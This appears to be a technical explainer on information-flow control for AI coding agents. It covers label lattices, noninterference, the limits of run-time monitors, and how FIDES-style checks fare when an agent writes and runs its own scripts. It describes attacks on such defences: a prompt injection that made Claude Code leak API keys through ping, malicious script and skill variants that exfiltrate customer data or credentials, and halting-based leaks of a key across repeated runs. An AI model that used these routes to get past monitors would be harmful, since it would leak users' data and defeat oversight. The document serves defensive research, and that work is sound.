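# Information-flow guarantees for AI agents that write and run code

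## Background: information-flow control and agents that run their own code

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that governs where data may go after a program has read it. A system labels each piece of data to record who may see it or how much to trust it. The labels stay with the data as programs copy and combine it, and the system checks them before the data reaches a place where it could do harm. Researchers developed the idea in the 1970s, with government and military computers as the standard example. More recently they have applied it to AI agents, where it can give firm guarantees as long as the system has information about what each of the agent's tools does with its inputs. The system lacks this information when an agent writes a program and then runs it.

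Ordinary access control, such as file permissions, controls which programs may open a file but not what they do with its contents. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) points out that to protect a secret with permissions alone, an owner would have to grant access only to programs that never leak it, and access control offers no way to tell which programs those are.

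### How a coding agent works

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, having them carried out and reading the results. The model only produces text. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the software around the model the harness. The harness supplies file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the same division at OpenAI, where the model proposes a command and a separate orchestrator runs it.

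*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `cat README.md` in a shell. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of calls before it produces a message for the user. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so a web page that the agent read at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth. When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, which is derived from the same material.

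An agent runs its own code in two steps. The model first writes a script, which the harness saves to disk. The model then issues a command such as `python summarise.py`, and the harness starts the interpreter. The harness adds the script's printed output to the prompt, and any files the script writes stay on disk, where later commands can read them.

The main threat is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nothing in that stream reliably separates the two. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this technique as indirect prompt injection. In one attack on Claude Code, text hidden in a code file told the agent to read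 API keys from a configuration file and pass them to `ping`, a network test command. The name lookup that `ping` performs carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. Training and filters make such attacks harder, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security outside it.

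### Labels, lattices and joins

The mathematics goes back to Denning's 1976 paper. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* describes a system by its security classes (now called labels), a relation listing which classes may flow into which, and an operator that gives the class of any combined result. Under mild assumptions, these form a lattice, a partial order in which every two labels have a least upper bound, or join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

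Denning derived this structure from the requirement that flow rules be consistent. Suppose a system allowed the assignment `c := a + b` but forbade `c := a`. A program could get around the ban by setting `b` to zero and running the permitted assignment. So the label of a sum has to be at least as restrictive as the label of each term. The flow relation also has to be transitive. Any sequence of individually secure operations is then secure, so a system can check one step at a time.

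For confidentiality, two labels are enough to start with, public below secret. Integrity works as a mirror image, with trusted below untrusted. Confidentiality keeps data from flowing to the wrong destinations, integrity keeps data from the wrong sources out of places that matter, and in both orders a higher label means more restrictions. Pairing the two gives a two-by-two lattice with four labels, from (public, trusted) at the bottom to (secret, untrusted) at the top. If an agent combines a company's customer list with text from a stranger's web page, the label of the result is the join, taken one component at a time:

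(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret ⊔ public, trusted ⊔ untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The result carries both restrictions, although neither input carried both. Labels can also be finer-grained. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use sets of permitted readers as labels, and the join of two labels is the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

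Data is labeled at sources, such as a file or a web request, and the labels are checked at sinks, such as a network send. The check is done by a reference monitor, a component that intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and can refuse it. In the scheme of Kolluri and colleagues, each tool call has a label for the context that produced it and a label for each argument, and the monitor allows the call only if all of them are at or below the limits in the policy. Two policies cover most of their cases. The first requires a consequential action to have a trusted context and, where it matters, trusted arguments. The second requires that everyone who receives data from a call be allowed to read it. The guarantee holds only if every part of the trusted computing base works correctly, including the monitor, the policy and the machinery that propagates the labels.

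Nobody can yet say reliably which of a language model's input tokens shaped a given output, so the safe default is to give the output the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. If the agent keeps adding to its prompt and never removes anything, that label can only stay the same or become more restrictive. Once the agent has read one secret file and one untrusted page, everything it writes for the rest of the session is labelled (secret, untrusted). Sabelfeld and Myers described the same effect in older systems as label creep. CaMeL and FIDES, two recent defences for agents, address it by keeping untrusted tool results out of the planning model's prompt where possible.

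### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow copies or computes with a value, as in `leak = secret`. An implicit flow reveals a value through which branch a program takes. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* has a compact example:

```
if ((secret % 2) == 0)
    leak = 0;
else
    leak = 1;
```

The secret doesn't appear on the right-hand side of either assignment, yet `leak` ends up holding the secret's last bit. A loop that did this for every bit would copy the whole secret.

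A branch can leak information even when the program skips it. Take Denning's statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, with `b` starting at 1. If `b` is still 1 afterwards, an observer learns that `a` was not zero, although no assignment took place. Denning considered this the main difficulty, because a program does not specify, or necessarily execute, all the operations that cause flows. One remedy is a program-counter label, which records the label of the data that decided which instruction is now running. The system joins it to the label of everything the program writes there. At run time, this catches flows in the branch taken. To cover the skipped branch too, the program-counter label must stay high after the `if` finishes, which brings back label creep. An analysis of the program's text can examine both branches before anything runs, and Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for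 Secure Information Flow* presents one simple enough to include in a compiler.

Many practical tools offer weaker guarantees. Taint tracking marks data from sources and follows the marks through a running program, usually along explicit flows only. It can undertaint, failing to mark data that a source has influenced, or overtaint, marking data that no source has influenced. Ignoring implicit flows is often tolerable for conventional software written by honest programmers, but less so for agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, notes that a guarantee that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. This is the case for agents, because the text an agent reads at one step determines which commands it issues at the next.

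### Noninterference and its exceptions

The property that a full mechanism aims for is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for groups of users: what one group does with certain commands has no effect on what another group can see. For a deterministic program P with a secret input s and a public input p, the usual form compares two runs:

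for all s₁, s₂ and p: public output of P(s₁, p) = public output of P(s₂, p)

Noninterference means that changing a program's secret inputs does not change its public outputs, which are those an outsider can observe. The integrity version replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", so an attacker who rewrites a web page cannot alter any trusted output. Because the definition compares runs with different inputs, a log of one run cannot show that a program satisfies it. The guarantee also depends on what counts as observable. A program may satisfy it for the text it prints and still leak secrets through how long it runs or whether it stops.

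Strict noninterference rules out many ordinary operations. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, mentions publishing an average computed from secret salaries, and a login screen, which reveals something about the password even when it rejects a guess. Declassification is a deliberate exception that lowers the secrecy of data, while endorsement is an exception that raises its integrity, or how far it is trusted. Both exceptions need to be narrowly defined. If a rule lets a shop log any four digits of a card number, an attacker can ask for a different four at each purchase and assemble the full number.

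Endorsement can save people work too. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks for the agent. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten. If the agent reads it without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls.

### Tools with contracts and opaque tools

All of this depends on knowing where data goes inside each tool. For many tools, someone can declare this in advance in a tool contract, which specifies what the tool reads, writes and sends, and how its output should be labelled. For example, the contract for `send_email(recipients, body)` could specify that the tool reads only its two arguments, sends the body only to the recipients, and returns a delivery notice labelled with the join of the two arguments' labels. The monitor can then check before each call whether these recipients may read this body.

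An opaque tool is one whose effects and data flows cannot be declared in advance, such as `run_shell(command)` or a Python interpreter. In the Codex tool definitions that Bolin prints, a weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude, and the shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. Neither argument list is a contract, but a developer who has read the weather tool's code could write one for it. Reading the shell tool's code would not help, because the command may search files, call a web service with `curl`, or start a Java program or a NodeJS server.

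Contracts also depend on trust in the tool's implementation. Kolluri and colleagues treat tool implementations as trusted in their threat model. This is reasonable for an email tool that a vendor wrote and tested, but much less reasonable for a script that the model just wrote with an attacker's page in its prompt.

Most current products don't use labels. Kim and colleagues compared the defences of six open-source agents, in versions from late 2025, and found no information-flow control in any of them. The defences of the three coding agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, included output checks, monitoring and human approval.

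### The summarise.py example

Suppose a company's agent has three pieces of material at hand:

- `customers.csv`, the customer list, labelled (secret, trusted)
- `status.txt`, a note on the company's service that anyone may read, labelled (public, trusted)
- a web page about how partners like their reports laid out, labelled (public, untrusted)

The user asks the agent to post a status report to a partner's site and gives the site's address. After reading the web page, the agent writes `summarise.py`, runs it to produce `report.txt`, and posts the report. Under Policy 1, customer data must not leave the company. Under Policy 2, untrusted text must not determine the recipient.

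A harmless script needs three lines:

```python
report = "Service status this week\n"
report += open("status.txt").read()
open("report.txt", "w").write(report)
```

The model could also have written a different script, either by mistake or because the web page contained an injection. Four versions of the script are worth distinguishing. The report is untrusted in all four, because the model had the web page in its prompt when it wrote the script.

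| Version of `summarise.py` | What it does | Correct label of `report.txt` | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-only | Reads `status.txt` and nothing else | (public, untrusted) | The agent may post the report to the user's address |
| Copying | Also pastes rows from `customers.csv` into the report | (secret, untrusted) | Posting breaks Policy 1 |
| Branching | Adds "Priority: high" if `customers.csv` has more than 1,000 lines | (secret, untrusted) | Posting breaks Policy 1, although no customer record appears in the report |
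| Self-posting | Writes the status-only report, but also sends `customers.csv` to an address from the web page | (public, untrusted) | The script breaks both policies before the agent posts anything |

The branching version violates a strict reading of Policy 1 because the report depends on the customer list. The company might well decide that revealing one bit about the size of its customer base is harmless, but that would be a declassification, which someone should have to approve.

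In all four cases the harness receives the same call, `python summarise.py`, so no rule based only on the call's visible arguments can label the output correctly every time. This is what it means for an opaque tool to leave the label of its output undefined. Joining the labels of the arguments yields (public, untrusted), because the command string contains no secret, and this lets the copying and branching versions through. Labelling every output (secret, untrusted) stops both, but it also stops the status-only report. Neither rule stops the self-posting version, which does its damage inside the tool before the output is labelled. The harness could inspect the script first, which would work for a script of three lines. But Python programs can load libraries, assemble new code while running and start other programs, and there are proven limits on what any monitor can enforce on such code.

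Policy 2 raises its own problem because the model issues the posting command after it has read the web page. Under the default rule, the address in that command is therefore untrusted, even if the model copied it faithfully from the user's request. To let the status-only report out, a system has to take the address from the request by a route that bypasses the model's reading of the page, or ask the user to endorse the address.

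### Three tests for a mechanism

Researchers have tried to restore the missing knowledge at several levels, from special interpreters to the operating system. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) groups approaches by how they limit exposure to data, track restrictions through computation, and decide when information may pass onward. A design can do well on any of these and still fail when the agent runs a script, so it helps to ask three narrower questions.

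**Does the guarantee hold for a program nobody has modelled?** A mechanism passes if it stops the copying, branching and self-posting versions of `summarise.py` without anyone having described the program to it beforehand. Partial passes are common, and an assessment should state exactly which versions the mechanism stops. For example, a tracker of explicit flows may catch the copied rows but miss the "Priority: high" line.

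**Does the system notice when it loses coverage?** Suppose a tracker follows values through Python, and the script passes the customer list to an external sorting program and reads the result back. The returned text has no labels. If the tracker treats unlabelled text as public, the list can leak undetected. If it assigns the most restrictive label or stops the run, it degrades gracefully, which means that when the system lacks knowledge of a tool, it refuses more or tracks more coarsely instead of silently letting data through. The `ping` attack on Claude Code is an example of silent failure. A provenance record, which lists the inputs, programs and steps behind a piece of data, can help expose such gaps if the recorder captured the step.

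**How much legitimate work can the agent still do?** A system that refuses every script satisfies both policies but is useless, so the status-only version must be allowed to run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences had cut task completion by up to 30%. They also think the usual comparison is unfair, because it sets a defended agent that may never ask for help against an undefended one that in effect has unlimited human approval. They instead propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions, along with the total number of interventions. Both numbers matter for `summarise.py`, because a mechanism could allow the status-only report by asking the user about every script. The 30% figure comes from tasks whose tools the researchers could fit with labels and policies in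 advance, and an agent with a shell may lose more.

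## What a monitor can guarantee about a program it cannot analyse

A harness that cannot analyse `summarise.py` can still observe each file the script opens and each connection it attempts as it runs, and can kill the script just before a forbidden step. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies such a monitor can enforce. Noninterference is not one of them, although a monitor can enforce stricter rules that imply it.

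### Safety properties

Schneider's monitors observe the steps of one running program and terminate it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protection work this way. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. A compiler is not a monitor in this sense, because it can examine the program's text and analyse all its possible runs.

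A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. The policy is a test on single runs, and a program complies if every one of its runs passes.
2. If a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it fails too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't overlook a violation in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. A run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

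Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Formally, a set Γ of permitted runs is a safety property if every run σ outside Γ has a finite beginning, σ[..i], that no continuation τ can bring back into Γ:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for all τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Schneider's main example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on kills the program if it tries to send anything. Access control is also a safety property. A guarantee that a paying customer will eventually get the service is not a safety property, because the service could still arrive however long the customer has waited.

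A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't guarantee that no user waits longer than ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory to cover events like clock ticks, which a monitor can observe but not prevent.

The rule against sending also covers only what the monitor defines as "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all. The `ping` attack on Claude Code worked because the approval rules missed one of the ways to send data.

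### Why noninterference needs more than one run

Noninterference fails Schneider's first condition. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a policy on single runs a trace property and model it as a set of permitted runs. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is itself a set of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. A limit on average response time across all runs is another example, because one slow run may be fine if the rest are fast.

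The branching version of `summarise.py` adds "Priority: high" only if the customer list has more than 1,000 lines. A harmless script could count the lines, discard the count and always add the phrase. If the company has 1,200 customers, both scripts open the same files in the same order and write the same report. Their reports differ only when the list has 1,000 lines or fewer, so nobody can tell from a log of the files opened and the text written in this run whether the script was the leaking one or the harmless one.

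A monitor that follows individual instructions would detect that the first script branches on the count. It could not determine what the script would have written if the test had gone the other way, which matters because nothing leaks if both branches add the same line.

If two runs of a deterministic program have the same public input but different secrets, and their public outputs differ, they prove that the program violates noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider introduce the term *k*-safety for policies where *k* runs are enough to expose any violation. This is why some systems run the same code several times to obtain noninterference.

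Removing runs from a program can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty such as noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A monitor cuts runs short, so its interventions can reveal secret information.

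### Enforcing a stricter rule

Schneider's solution is to enforce a safety property that implies the absence of forbidden flows. The rule against sending after a file read can serve as such a property if "file" means a secret file. Until the script first reads a secret file, nothing it does can depend on the contents, including its decision to read, and after that it sends nothing. Apart from timing, an outsider watching the network therefore sees the same messages whatever the customer list contains.

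This rule stops the self-posting version of `summarise.py` because that version reads `customers.csv` before sending it. The copying and branching versions leave the posting to a later command. To stop them, the monitor has to apply the same restriction to `report.txt`, which the script wrote after reading `customers.csv`. The status-only version never opens `customers.csv`, so the monitor allows it.

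The rule also refuses harmless programs. A script might count the customers for a local log and then write the same status report it always writes, but the monitor would still treat the report as secret. Schneider notes the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all and therefore implies every safety property.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies a rule of this kind to agents' shell commands. If a script reads one file and later writes another, the system counts this as a flow of data from the first to the second, even if the bytes are unrelated. On two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless sessions it could fully trace. These rates are modest, but they depend on how often ordinary work touches secret files, so an agent that works mostly in a customer database would be blocked more often.

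### Why no checker can be exact

Analysing a script's text first would avoid some of these refusals, but no analysis gets every script right. Consider this one, where `q` is any procedure that takes no input and prints nothing:

```python
secret = open("customers.csv").read()
q()
print(secret)
```

Suppose a script runs a program `q` and then prints the customer list. If `q` runs forever, the script prints nothing, whatever the list contains, so the script leaks exactly when `q` halts. A checker that classified every such script correctly would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

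Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Noninterference, defined over inputs and outputs, is such a property.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs, and one meant to guarantee that nothing leaks must reject some harmless ones. The theorem sets no minimum rate for these errors on the scripts that agents actually write, so better checkers are worth building. A language model that reviews scripts is also an algorithm, so the same limit applies. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the number of possible states is far too large to search.

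### A leak through an assignment that never ran

A tracker that follows labels through the interpreter has much more information than a monitor that only observes file reads and network sends. Even so, it can miss a leak completely. Denning demonstrated this in 1976 with a short program by Fenton, who had designed an early label-tracking machine. In Python, with a secret bit `a`, the program is:

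```python
b = False
c = False
if not a:
    c = True
if not c:
    b = True
```

Suppose the tracker lets labels change as the program runs, joins the program-counter label to every assignment, and restores that label at the end of each `if`. The two possible runs go as follows:

| Step | `a` is `True` | `a` is `False` |
|---|---|---|
| `b = False`, `c = False` | Both variables are public | Both variables are public |
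| `if not a: c = True` | The test fails, and `c` stays `False` and public | The test succeeds, and `c` becomes `True` and secret |
| `if not c: b = True` | The test succeeds on a public value, and `b` becomes `True` and public | The test fails, and `b` stays `False` and public |
| Result | `b` is `True`, labelled public | `b` is `False`, labelled public |

In both runs, `b` ends up equal to `a` and has a public label. The tracker raises the label of `c` only when the program assigns to it, and the program changes `b` only when that assignment has not happened.

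The problem comes from letting labels change. Fenton proved that if every variable has a fixed label, checking only the assignments that run is enough. But nobody has labelled the variables in a script that a model has just written. In *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, Russo and Sabelfeld found that once labels can change, a purely run-time tracker that misses no leaks must stop some programs that a static analysis would accept.

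Denning describes two early repairs. Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed undoing, at the end of a branch, any assignment in it that raised a variable's label. In the example, this resets `c` to `False`, so `b` becomes `True` whatever `a` was. This stops the leak, but the program no longer does what its programmer wrote. In Denning's own repair, the compiler finds every variable that a branch might change and inserts an instruction that raises its label whether or not the branch runs. This requires the program's text and a complete list of the variables the branch could change.

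Splitting the program between two processes that share `c`, which is close to how an agent works, does not stop the leak either. Suppose the first command creates an empty file, `small.flag`, only if the company has 1,000 customers or fewer. The second command writes "Priority: high" if that file is missing. At a larger company the first command creates nothing, so there is no file to label, and the second command never opens anything secret. To prevent this, Denning proposed raising the label of everything the first process might have written to. For an arbitrary script, that could be every file it has permission to write.

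### The no-sensitive-upgrade rule

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, showed that a run-time check can guarantee noninterference without analysing the branches that a program skips. Their no-sensitive-upgrade rule stops the program when it tries to assign to a public variable while the program-counter label is secret.

In Fenton's example, the rule changes only the run in which `a` is `False`. That run reaches `c = True` inside a branch that depends on the secret while `c` is public, so the program stops. When `a` is `True`, the program skips the assignment and finishes with `b` equal to `True`. Every run that finishes now ends with `b` equal to `True`, so the final value of `b` no longer reveals anything.

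The rule also stops programs that leak nothing. A later paper by the same authors, Austin and Flanagan (2010), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, gives an example that amounts to this:

```python
urgent = False
if customer_count > 1000:
    urgent = True
print("Service status this week")
```

The script prints the same text in every case and never reads `urgent`. With 1,200 customers, the rule still stops it at the assignment. The rule also stops another of their examples, which overwrites the variable with a constant right after the branch and so removes any trace of the secret. A programmer can avoid the problem by marking `urgent` as secret before the branch, but only if they know where the mark has to go.

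The 2010 paper relaxes the rule by adding a third label for partially leaked data, which is secret in this run but might have a public label in another. A program may now assign to `urgent` inside the branch. It has to stop only if it later uses the partially leaked value in a sensitive way, such as to decide another branch. The harmless script above finishes, and Fenton's program still stops, at its second `if`.

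Austin and Flanagan also show how to place the missing marks automatically. During a test phase, whenever the program would have stopped, the system inserts a mark and continues. The system provides no information-flow guarantee during that phase, but unnecessary stops become less frequent as the marks accumulate. This suits a web application that many people run in the same form. An agent that writes a new script for each task and runs it once has no comparable test phase.

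### What stopping a program reveals

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule keeps the value of `a` out of the results of Fenton's program, but someone who knows the program and notices whether it finished still learns that value.

Austin and Flanagan therefore prove a weaker guarantee, termination-insensitive noninterference. For a deterministic program P it reads:

for all s₁, s₂ and p: if P(s₁, p) and P(s₂, p) both finish, their public outputs are equal

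The definition does not cover pairs of runs in which one finishes and the other stops early or loops forever. If a program publishes its output only at the end, this gap can leak at most one bit per run. In the branching version of `summarise.py`, the rule stops the script when it tries to add "Priority: high" to a public report. The partner then receives a report only if the company has 1,000 customers or fewer, and can infer from whether one arrives if the company has more than that.

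A program that prints while it runs can leak more. Suppose the number of customers is secret, and a script prints 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches that number, then loops forever without printing. The last number printed reveals the secret. Some definitions of security permit this because they require only that, when two runs differ only in their secrets, the output of one be the beginning of the output of the other. Leaking a secret of *k* bits this way can take up to 2ᵏ printed numbers, which is practical for a customer count but not for a 128-bit key.

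An agent can leak the key faster because it can run more than one script. An injected instruction could cause the agent to run 128 short scripts, each of which stops or finishes depending on one bit of the key. If the harness adds "finished" or "stopped" to the model's prompt as public information, 128 runs reveal the whole key. The bound of one bit per run is therefore reassuring only if something also limits the number of runs, or if the harness labels each run's outcome as secret. Labelling outcomes as secret brings back label creep. Researchers have also found leaks through halting in CaMeL, which runs model-written code in its own interpreter.

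Denning described a version of this attack in 1976. A program that has access to a number x could commit x violations, and its owner could learn x by counting the aborted operations in the log. One remedy was to log no violations, or only those past some limit, but this makes debugging harder. The same trade-off applies to a coding agent, which relies on error messages to repair its scripts.

### Evidence collected before a tool runs

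*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, it is unsafe to examine a tool once, approve it and then stop checking its calls. Its example is a mail skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions that an agent can load. The code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the instructions tell the model how to compose the body. The skill has a harmless and a malicious variant, with identical code and interfaces. The harmless variant's instructions prescribe a fixed template, while the malicious variant's tell the model to copy a password or other credential from its context.

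Li and colleagues consider a gate that reviews evidence about a tool before admitting it. For each point where data can leave the system, the gate decides either to keep checking calls or to stop checking them. Language models are partly random, so the definition of a sound gate compares probabilities. With the gate's decisions in force, changing the secret may shift the distribution of what leaves at any point by at most δ, in every context an attacker can arrange:

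for all contexts and all secrets s₀, s₁: d(output given s₀, output given s₁) ≤ δ

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. When δ = 0, the secret has no effect.

Theorem 1 rests on two conditions:

- **C1:** The evidence leads to the same judgement for a safe variant and a leaking variant that share the same code and interface.
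- **C2:** The attacker can produce a context in which the leaking variant exceeds δ once checking stops.

If both hold, any sound gate that relies only on this evidence and leaves the checks at other exits unchanged must keep checking both variants. The gate has the same evidence for both, so it makes the same decision for both. If it stopped checking, the attacker could use the context from C2 to make the leaking variant violate the definition of soundness. Sound gates do exist, since a gate that checks everything is sound.

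The theorem relies mostly on C1, and whether C1 holds depends on the evidence. A proof about the mail skill's code can establish that the code never reads credentials, but it doesn't constrain what the model puts in the message body. Neither does checking the code against its declared interface. A reviewer who reads the instructions has a better chance of catching the problem, but an automated reviewer fails if an attacker can change the instructions' meaning without changing the features it extracts. Li and colleagues don't claim that every text reviewer has this weakness.

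The theorem does not apply when there is evidence that distinguishes the safe variant from the leaking one. One way to get that evidence is to analyse the agent's full behaviour, including how the model responds to the instructions, but a sound analysis would have to solve the hard part of the problem.

Li and colleagues also prove that a gate can safely stop checking a tool whose code determines what it sends out, if two conditions hold. The first is a proof that, for any fixed inputs, the tool's output doesn't depend on the secret. The second is that the inputs don't depend on the secret either. A library call with arguments fixed in the code can meet both conditions. The mail skill fails the second because the model writes the message body from a context that may contain the secret.

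The theorem also doesn't cover approval based on a trusted publisher, because that approval relies on trust in the tool's maker rather than evidence of how the tool behaves. PACE checks each call just before it runs, when the actual arguments and the user's request are available.

The argument applies especially to a general Python tool. The interpreter is the same program whether the agent gives it the status-only script or the copying one, so reviewing the interpreter cannot justify trusting its output. The harness can get evidence that distinguishes the two scripts by examining each one after the model writes it, within the limits of Rice's theorem.

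## Labels checked at the tool call

FIDES, an agent planner from Microsoft, checks labels just before each tool runs, when the harness can still refuse the call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and several later systems build on it or use it as a baseline. It works well for tools with accurate contracts, but with a shell it either blocks nearly everything or leaves what happens inside the tool unchecked.

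### How FIDES labels a session

FIDES attaches labels to messages, to tool arguments and to the stored data that tools can read or write. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The user's request enters the history, normally labelled (public, trusted).
2. The planner keeps one label for the whole history, the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. The model's response gets the label of the history that produced it.
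4. If the response is a tool call, the call and each argument the model wrote carry that label. The harness compares them with the policy and runs the tool only if the check passes.
5. The tool's result gets a new label:

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels of the arguments ⊔ labels of everything in R(f)

R(f) is the set of stored data that the tool f may read, and W(f) is the set it may write. Everything in W(f) gets the same label as the tool's result. A developer has to supply both sets, which are the core of a tool contract.

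Step 2 produces label creep, which can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a plain planner using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, completed 93.3% of tasks without policy checks and 20.0% with them.

### Hiding values from the planner

FIDES slows the growth of this label by keeping restrictive data out of the history. When a tool returns a value whose label is more restrictive than the history's, FIDES stores the value in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model may still read an email's date while the body stays hidden.

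Suppose the user asks the agent to forward the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls `read_emails`, receives the name `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to `send_message`. FIDES then replaces the name with the emails' text, which keeps its original label. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so the policy can require both to be trusted and still accept an untrusted message.

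Other tasks depend on what the emails contain. The model can inspect a variable, which raises the history's label, or it can send a question about the variable to a second language model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another variable. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed format and record that format in the label. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a free string. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no, because it gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the agent.

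### The guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take the sequence of actions the agent performed in one run, and let g be the effect of that sequence on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires:

for all d₁ and d₂ with the same public parts: g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public parts

Explicit secrecy means that replaying the same actions with different secrets would leave the public data unchanged. It does not cover the agent's choice of actions, as noninterference would.

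For example, an agent that has read the customer list might send the variable `#note_a` if there are more than 1,000 customers and `#note_b` otherwise. Both notes are public, so a policy that checks only the labels of arguments allows either message, and a recipient who knows the rule learns whether the list has more than 1,000 customers. This is the same leak as in the branching version of `summarise.py`, except that the model does the branching. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would in effect forbid any tool that writes public data from running after any tool that may have read secrets.

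The proof treats the model as a deterministic function and leaves out timing and the size of network packets. It also assumes that R(f) and W(f) include everything the tool might read or write.

### Measured security and utility

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the plain planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The researchers reviewed the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluded a few misjudged cases from this last result.

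They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This tests the enforcement separately from labelling errors, because no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. But a company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it could make such errors.

The share of tasks completed with GPT-4o, when nobody was attacking, was:

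| Environment | Plain planner, no checks | Plain planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because the policy already allowed many of the travel tools in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES reached 68% on travel. Some failures will remain with any model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

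### FIDES with a shell

In the `summarise.py` example, FIDES would hide the partner's web page in a variable. The agent could then write the script in either of two ways.

If the agent inspects the page and writes the script itself, its history becomes (public, untrusted), and so does the call `run_shell("python summarise.py")`. A policy that requires a trusted context for every shell command blocks the call, whichever version of the script is on disk. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser policy for tools that send data out, which also allows an untrusted call if everyone who receives the data may read it. This policy allows the call because the only data visible in it is a harmless command string, and the self-posting version of the script then sends out the customer list.

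Alternatively, the second language model could write the script from the hidden page. The planner saves the result to `summarise.py` without reading it and then issues the same command. The planner's history and the command string are both still trusted, so even the strict policy allows the call. The file has an untrusted label, but the two standard policies check only the call and its arguments, not the files that the command will execute. An injection in the page can therefore still reach the Python interpreter through the script, even though the planner never reads it.

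Once the script has run, the labels become very coarse. R(`run_shell`) has to include every file the agent's account can read, including `customers.csv`. The printed output therefore becomes (secret, untrusted), as does every file the account can write, possibly including `status.txt`. The agent then needs approval to post even the status-only report. It also can't read its own error messages without inspecting them and accepting their label for the rest of the session.

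### Contracts for an opaque tool

A developer who adds `run_shell` to such a system has to choose some contract for it. The main options have different effects on the two policies:

| Contract | Policy 1: customer data stays inside | Policy 2: untrusted text does not pick the recipient | Work that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the command is harmless | Fails for the copying, branching and self-posting versions | Fails for the self-posting version | All of it |
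| Assume the worst about the output | Holds for later posts, fails for the self-posting version | Fails for the self-posting version | Scripts run, but posting their results needs approval |
| Assume the worst about the call as well | Holds | Holds | Every command needs approval while secret files are readable and the network is reachable |
| Declare each command separately | Holds where the declarations are correct | Holds where the declarations are correct | Simple commands run freely |

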